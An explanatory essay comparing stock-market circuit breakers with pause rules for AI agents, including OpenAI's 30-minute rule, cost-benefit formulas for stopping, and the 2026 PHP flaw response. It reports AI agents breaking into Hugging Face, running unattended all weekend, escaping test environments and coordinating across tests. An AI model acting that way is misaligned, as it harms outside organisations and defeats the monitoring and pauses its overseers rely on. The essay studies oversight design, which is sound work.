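China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it was open for only about 15 minutes in total. The limits were so close together that selling after the first halt could easily push the market to the second, as had happened in New York in 1997.

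Many traders suspect that prices accelerate towards a limit as they get near it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. During a halt, investors can't change their holdings, even in response to news. If the market is down 6% and the halt comes at 7%, someone who might need to sell in the next 15 minutes has a reason to sell now. Selling pushes the market closer to the 7% limit, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

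Trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 fits the model. As the market approached the limit, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. But large falls tend to bring more turbulence even in a market without a limit, and the two effects are hard to separate. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a similar pull on individual shares that were rising towards their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt, but only a small group of shares hit their ceilings.

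The exchanges dispute the magnet effect. Researchers at their trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts in March 2020. The working group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold for a halt, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the next threshold, 13%. Two near misses are weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely without making it certain. The halt on 16 March also began one second after the opening, which left people no time to rush to sell before it.

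Both sides may be right, but about different limits. A 15-minute halt harms an investor much less than being shut out until the next day, as in China, so it should cause less of a rush. The US market has never come close to its 20% limit, and the working group drew no conclusion about whether that limit would act as a magnet.

Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that limits should be wider in markets that normally swing more, such as China's. Chen also thinks regulators should look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly, and saw no obvious ones before the halts of March 2020. But someone would have to recognise disorder while it was happening, and in the flash crash the familiar signs of a healthy market stayed reassuring while prices collapsed. A percentage fall is a crude measure, but a computer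 can calculate it every second and nobody has to interpret it. As a compromise, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading based on how much prices are swinging instead of how far they have fallen. This weakens the magnet effect in the paper's model, and still doesn't require anyone to diagnose disorder.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a pause rule for its experiments. Software monitors the agents' reasoning and actions, and pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

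The new rule requires anyone who wants to continue a test after an alert to show that the alert is false. When on-call staff advised on 27 June that a test did not need to stop, the burden of proof was instead on anyone who wanted to stop it.

The change matters only for alerts that staff can't resolve in time. Suppose they receive 100 severe alerts and, within 30 minutes, show that 60 are false and 10 are real. They can't decide about the other 30, of which 6 are real. If staff stop only the activities they have shown to be dangerous, they stop 10 and let 6 real incidents continue. If they instead stop everything they haven't shown to be safe, they stop all 16 real incidents, along with 24 harmless activities.

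On 27 June, staff had a largely correct explanation for the behaviour and still let the test run. The rule would prevent this only if "false" means that the behaviour didn't happen or crossed no boundary, not that somebody can explain it.

The pause also relies on people to carry it out. At Hugging Face, the agents were able to carry on all weekend because no one responded. OpenAI says it is working on infrastructure that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short period.

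Market halts end automatically. OpenAI's rule doesn't say when a paused activity may resume, though OpenAI plans to specify who can approve restarting it. A halt in share trading can safely expire after 15 minutes because buyers and sellers use the time to reconsider. Agents that have found a way out of their test environment can still use it when the pause ends, so somebody has to understand the problem before restarting them.

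Other laboratories and lawmakers have adopted related rules with different triggers for stopping. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July before it knew what Claude had done online. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. That promise concerns decisions that take months and gives little guidance to someone responding to an urgent incident at night.

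The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can halt it with a stop button or similar control. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Like OpenAI's rule, this suspension rule doesn't require proof of danger, but it sets no deadline in minutes. It covers only systems in use, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's internal tests.

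### When is stopping worth it?

The test of whether Knight should have disconnected works for any alert. With $p$ as the chance that the alert is real, $L$ as the loss that stopping now would avoid and $C$ as the cost of stopping, it becomes

$$pL > C.$$

Of the 30 unresolved alerts in the example, 6 were real, so $p$ is 20%. Pausing is worthwhile if the loss it would avoid in a real incident is more than five times the cost of the pause. If a pause costs $20,000 in lost computing and staff time, that loss has to exceed $100,000. An agent that breaks into another company could easily cause a loss that large.

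$L$ includes only the harm still to come, so it may be close to zero once an agent has deleted a database. $C$ also varies widely. Researchers can often resume a paused test where it stopped, but pausing a service that people depend on may harm them directly.

The same numbers show when staff can afford 30 minutes to investigate. If they paused all 100 activities at once, they would pay for 100 pauses. Investigating first spares them 60, but the 16 real incidents continue for half an hour. If each does $r$ dollars of harm a minute, investigating first is cheaper when

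$$60C > 16 \times 30 \times r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < \frac{C}{8}.$$

If a pause costs $20,000, the limit is $2,500 a minute. A 30-minute allowance therefore assumes that harm builds up fairly slowly. That is fast enough for an intruder who needs hours to get from one server to the next, but Knight lost about $10 million a minute. OpenAI's allowance also starts only when staff receive the alert, and OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the software finding something, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. The agents in the Hugging Face attack would take about 330 actions in an hour at the average pace of their busiest day.

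### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, thousands of organisations had to make this kind of decision at once. AI-assisted research had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites. Either flaw could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation had planned to announce the flaws and release a fix later that month, but details leaked on Tuesday 20 October, and it rushed out the fix the next day.

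In between, website owners knew what was wrong but had no official fix, and they couldn't tell whether attackers already had a working method. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't fix the flaws immediately to consider going offline. Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) reports that Finland shut down its government's public web services and the BBC took some pages offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took down some systems as a "precautionary measure". The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline, according to McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026).

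Reports that day disagreed about the danger. In *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, Krebs (2026) wrote that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. In *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, Greig (2026) quoted a security company that had seen many attempts but no successes and expected that to change soon. Both accounts could be accurate, because "exploiting" can mean either attempted or successful break-ins.

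The case for going offline didn't depend on settling this. Suppose a council's website gives access to residents' records, a day offline costs £10,000 and a break-in would cost £2 million. Going offline is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 0.5%. A club whose site holds only match results might lose £200 by going offline and £2,000 if it had to rebuild the site, so its threshold is 10%. The fix was also close, which limited the time offline. Wikimedia finished its emergency maintenance at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

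Owners of old websites had a harder choice. A researcher quoted by Greig estimated that about half of all PHP sites ran versions that would not get the regular update. For these owners, "offline until we install the fix" could mean weeks of work, while $C$ kept growing.

Later evidence showed that the danger was real. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unprotected server that held $2,000 in bitcoin as bait. Somebody also got past the filters Cloudflare had installed to block attacks on its customers, after Cloudflare invited people to try. But SC Media UK reported in late October that mass attacks had not happened, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction.

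We can't answer that from the lack of mass attacks. Sites that went offline or installed the fix quickly may have helped prevent them, or attackers may have found the flaws harder to use than people feared. It is fairer to judge each organisation by the costs and the range of plausible risks it could have known about on 21 October. Some probably did shut down sites where an attack would have done little harm.

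Going offline also didn't show whether an intruder had already been in, so organisations that stopped first still had to investigate later. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* that Amazon later found an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October and advised organisations to check their records from that date.

### How an attacker could use a pause rule

If defenders pause a system whenever they can't rule out danger, an attacker can force a pause without breaking in. Suppose an AI service does $20,000 worth of work an hour and pauses for an hour after each severe alert that staff can't explain. An outsider who finds a way to set off five such alerts a day costs the company $100,000 a day. Staff may then ignore the alerts or switch the rule off, which leaves the service exposed to a real attack.

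Market-wide halts are hard to abuse in this way because pushing the S&P 500 down by 7% would take an enormous amount of money. The once-a-day limit on the 7% and 13% halts also prevents repeated stops. The same limit would be dangerous in a pause rule for AI agents, since an attacker could use up the day's pause with a false alarm and then start the real attack.

Narrower pauses give the attacker less to gain. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt tests by the type of agent or task, so a false alarm in one of a hundred tests wouldn't have to stop the other ninety-nine. But agents may be working together across tests, as OpenAI's were in July, and pausing only the test that raised the alert would leave most of them running.

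After the PHP leak, a warning alone led hundreds of websites to go offline within about a day. The warning was genuine, and PHP's own security team issued a notice the same evening. Someone who could forge such a notice convincingly might cause similar outages without knowing of any flaw. Checking that a warning comes from the people who maintain the software takes a few minutes, and even a defender who means to stop first and investigate later usually has time to do this first.
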